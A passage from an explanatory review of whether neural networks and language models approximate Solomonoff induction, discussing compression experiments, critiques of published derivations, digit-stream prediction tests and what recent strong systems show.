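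Approximation also weakens the usual argument that the choice of reference machine matters little. If two machines' measures of complexity differ by at most c bits, the exact predictor for one machine loses only about c extra bits when evaluated using the other. For an approximate predictor, the bound contains a term on the order of 4^c × η. That term is about 10,000 when c = 10 and η = 0.01, and when c = 1,000 it is so large that the bound is meaningless.

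Language models measurably depart from the Bayesian ideal. Suppose the order of some coin tosses doesn't matter, and a Bayesian learner gives the next toss a 60 per cent chance of heads. Its forecast for the following toss will depend on how the next one lands, but the average of the possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 60 per cent. According to the review, Falck and colleagues tested leading language models for this property and found systematic violations. The theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network, so the violations don't refute it, but they show that the models were not at the optimum it describes.

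### Whether networks prefer short explanations

When training data are limited, what a network learns depends heavily on its inductive bias. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite research by Dingle, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and others, which found that networks with randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions. This happens because many more settings of the weights produce a given simple function than a given complicated one, which resembles the coin-tossing argument behind Solomonoff's prior. The resulting bias favours simplicity, as Solomonoff's prior does, but doesn't assign functions exactly the same probabilities.

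*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, by Will Troiani and Daniel Murfet, relates the two kinds of simplicity mathematically. Troiani and Murfet study a learner that starts with a prior over a network's weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. They build a single program that picks weights at random from this prior, in finer and finer detail, and then prints data according to them. The probability that the program prints a given sequence is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability the Bayesian learner gives that sequence. Solomonoff's sum includes this program, so by dominance his predictor loses at most a fixed number of bits compared with the Bayesian learner.

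For independent data from a fixed source, such a learner's total loss after n observations is known to exceed that of the best setting of the weights by roughly λ × log n, where λ measures the model's effective complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of adjustable parameters, so a model with a million parameters would lose about 10 million extra bits over a million observations. In a network, many settings of the weights can do the same thing, so λ may be far smaller. If λ were 5,000, the extra loss over the same number of observations would be about 100,000 bits.

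The theorem shows that Solomonoff's predictor does nearly as well as such a learner or better. It doesn't show that the learner does nearly as well as Solomonoff's predictor, which would have to be true for networks to approximate universal induction. The theorem also applies to exact Bayesian updating over the weights, while ordinary training adjusts only a single setting of them.

### What compression shows

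Any predictor can be used as a compressor, so researchers have tested language models by having them compress data very unlike their training text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, compressed small image patches to 48.0 per cent of their size, compared with 61.7 per cent for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. Chinchilla was trained on text, so it must have found the regularities in images and sound largely from the data it was compressing.

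That is some of the best evidence that a trained network can learn from raw data of an unfamiliar kind. However, these figures don't include the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while the data it compressed was one gigabyte. Anyone who had to send the model along with the compressed file would do better to use PNG.

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues tested small networks in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), counting the weights as part of the compressed size. Networks with up to 20 million weights compressed a gigabyte of data better than standard compressors, but only if they had been trained on that kind of data. A network trained on text and images compressed new images well but did poorly on audio, whereas an ideal universal predictor would not need to be trained on audio first. Networks seem to become able to compress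 unfamiliar kinds of data somewhere between 20 million and a few billion weights, though the larger models were also trained on more varied text.

Good compression also doesn't show that a network looks for short programs. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that an ordinary compressor can do well just by exploiting repetition and uneven frequencies. They propose comparing sequences that look equally regular by these measures but come from programs of different lengths. The digits of π would suit such a test because counting frequencies doesn't help to predict them, but only if one could be sure that the network had not memorised them.

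### Two derivations about language models

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei claim to prove that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction.

Their construction starts with a trained model and a text. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, uses the model's predictions to compress the text into a file whose length is close to the model's total log loss. A program that contains this file can recover the text and then use the model to continue it. There is one such program for each random seed, a number that determines the continuation. Summing 2^(−program length) over these programs gives a lower bound on Solomonoff's M. As the model improves, the file gets shorter and the lower bound rises.

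The argument is sound so far, but a lower bound can rise without approaching the quantity it bounds. M also includes the contributions of every other program that prints the text, and there is no proof that these are small. Zenil and colleagues make the same objection.

Going from lower bounds on M to predictions requires a further assumption, because a prediction compares two values of M. Suppose M assigns a probability of 0.09 to the text followed by a 1, and 0.01 to the text followed by a 0. Lower bounds of 0.001 and 0.009, respectively, are both correct, but they suggest that a 0 is nine times as likely as a 1, when the reverse is true under M. Wan and Mei simply assume that comparing the bounds gives about the same result as comparing the values of M. Zenil and colleagues note that a later version of the work states this assumption openly.

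The argument also applies to a useless model that gives every word the same probability. The same algebra shows that the constructed sum also gives every word equal probability, and the assumption would make this an approximation to Solomonoff induction too. The formula reproduces whatever the model predicts, so it can't be evidence that the model predicts well.

Wan and Mei also build the model's weights into the reference machine, so that the programs don't have to include them. For a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, this shortens each program by 112 billion bits. Every training step therefore changes the reference machine, and with it the M that the model is supposed to approach. This is an example of Sterkenburg's objection that any method counts as an approximation, given a suitable machine.

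The proof also miscounts bits. It adds two extra bits for every token (a word or part of a word), whereas arithmetic coding needs only a small fixed number for the whole text. As written, this makes the constructed sum shrink by a factor of four per token relative to the model's own probability for the text. M can't shrink like that on this machine, because a short program can sample from the built-in model. After 100 tokens, the sum and M would differ by a factor of about 2^200, which contradicts the assumption that they are close. Correcting the count removes the contradiction but doesn't prove the assumption.

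Wan and Mei argue that if language models approximate Solomonoff induction, they should learn most from examples that are currently hard for them. They gave four models ten examples each for three classification tasks, such as spotting spam. Hard examples gave higher accuracy than easy ones in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. The finding is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction, because many kinds of learner would benefit more from examples they get wrong than from ones they get right.

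Zenil and colleagues argue the opposite from the mathematics of log loss. The average loss equals a fixed amount plus a penalty for departing from the distribution of the training data, so the best possible model reproduces that distribution. The formula does not list programs or give more weight to short ones, so training on log loss does not by itself produce Solomonoff's predictor.

This is correct, but the case for amortised inference starts from the same formula. If the training data come from random programs, reproducing the data's distribution is Solomonoff induction. The formula shows that the loss doesn't provide a preference for short programs, so that preference has to come from the data or the network's design. Zenil and colleagues accept this, though their paper's title overstates what they derive. They say that random programs supplied the structure in Grau-Moya and colleagues'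 experiment, and that a network could in principle learn a procedure like Solomonoff's.

Neither derivation shows how close a language model comes to universal induction. That depends on which sources generate human writing, how closely their mixture resembles a universal prior, and how well the network has learned that mixture.

### Testing language models on streams of digits

Zenil and colleagues also tested language models directly. They listed 177,591 simple programs that print endless streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and gave shorter programs more weight. "Print 1 for ever" takes 3.58 bits, while some rules that calculate each digit from the previous two take 20.43. They then gave streams of bare digits to 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next digit.

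The models were compared with a simple method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. By dominance, a mixture that gives this method a weight of one tenth loses at most 3.32 bits to it on any stream. Each of the 26 models lost more than that on its worst stream of 24 digits. The best model lost 4.5 bits, the median 36.5 (about 1.5 per digit) and the worst 128.

That is a poor result, but 3.32 bits is a strict standard. On a machine where the counting method takes 100 bits to write down, Solomonoff's predictor could fall nearly 100 bits behind the counting method. Dominance requires the gap to stop growing eventually. Over 256 digits, it levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits for the three models nearest the standard, but kept growing for three others. If it never stopped, those three would lack the guarantee, but 256 digits are too few to show that.

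Another of their tests checked whether any weighted mixture of the listed programs could produce the models' predictions. In 80 of 91 cases none could, and the other 11 measurements were too noisy to tell. Solomonoff's predictor would fail this test too, because it gives weight to every program, including those not on the list.

Putting a space after each digit also changed some of the findings, including an apparent improvement with size in one family of models. The tests discarded any probability that a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, which was up to 83 per cent of the total. The experiment is good evidence that these language models are unreliable on bare streams of symbols, but weaker evidence about what they can do with the kinds of data they learned from.

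In a separate experiment, Zenil and colleagues compared ways of finding a hidden rule from its first 16 bits of output. A small Transformer trained only on those bits predicted the next 64 with 54 per cent accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Methods that searched a list of 11,250 possible rules did better, as expected, because the list contained the right one. Their accuracy was 65 per cent when they gave shorter rules more weight and 75 per cent when they treated every rule that fitted the data as equally likely, so preferring short rules made the predictions worse in this case.

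### What the strongest systems show

The strongest systems of late 2026 can do far more than the models in these tests. They have helped prove famous theorems, in some cases with formal proofs that a computer can check step by step.

In principle, a very simple program could have found any such proof by listing every possible text in the checking language and testing each one, but this would have taken vastly longer than the age of the universe. So these achievements mainly show how much a trained network can narrow a search, since it was already clear what unlimited computation could do here.

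It is harder to say how much of this ability came from raw data. Such systems learn from human writing, then through reinforcement learning, and use tools such as proof checkers. Zenil and colleagues say that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are "no longer purely statistical LLMs" because they combine a language model with explicit programs and checks. When a checker rejects a bad proof, the system receives a correction that predicting text alone would not have provided. Its success therefore does not cleanly test whether minimising log loss leads to universal induction.

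If text counts as raw data, these systems are strong evidence that a learner can start with meaningless symbols and learn to do research mathematics. However, the text contained centuries of mathematics, including the definitions and most of the methods that a proof needs. The systems have gone beyond what people had written, but they did so in a subject where a computer can check each answer without observing the world.

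A small experiment with the board game Othello involved less human help. The review describes a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves, with no description of the board. The network still developed an internal representation of which pieces were where. A chess network by Ruoss and colleagues plays well without searching ahead, but it learned from 530 million positions labeled with a strong chess program's evaluations, so much of its skill came from that program's search.

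The evidence is weaker for sensory data. The review describes BALROG, a set of six difficult game environments in which the best models tested made only modest progress and often did worse when they received images of the game. Those models were older than the strongest systems of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, one would expect this pattern from systems that learned more from human writing than from observing the world. Success with text doesn't prove that a network could learn physics from webcam footage, though these results don't show that it couldn't.

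Interactive tasks differ again because the learner's own actions produce some of the data. According to the review, leading language models could explain the best strategy for noughts and crosses in tests but often failed to play it, and showing them more expert games frequently didn't help. The review described performance on interactive tasks as still brittle in early 2026. Such findings can become outdated quickly, however, as Astra later achieved a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with software that preserved its reasoning.

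The review's most ambitious example of amortised inference in an agent is AdA, which trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Given a new task with only a reward as feedback, AdA adapted within a handful of attempts, about as fast as people do. It could learn so quickly because its training had prepared it for tasks of that kind, and the simulation's designers had chosen which kinds to include.
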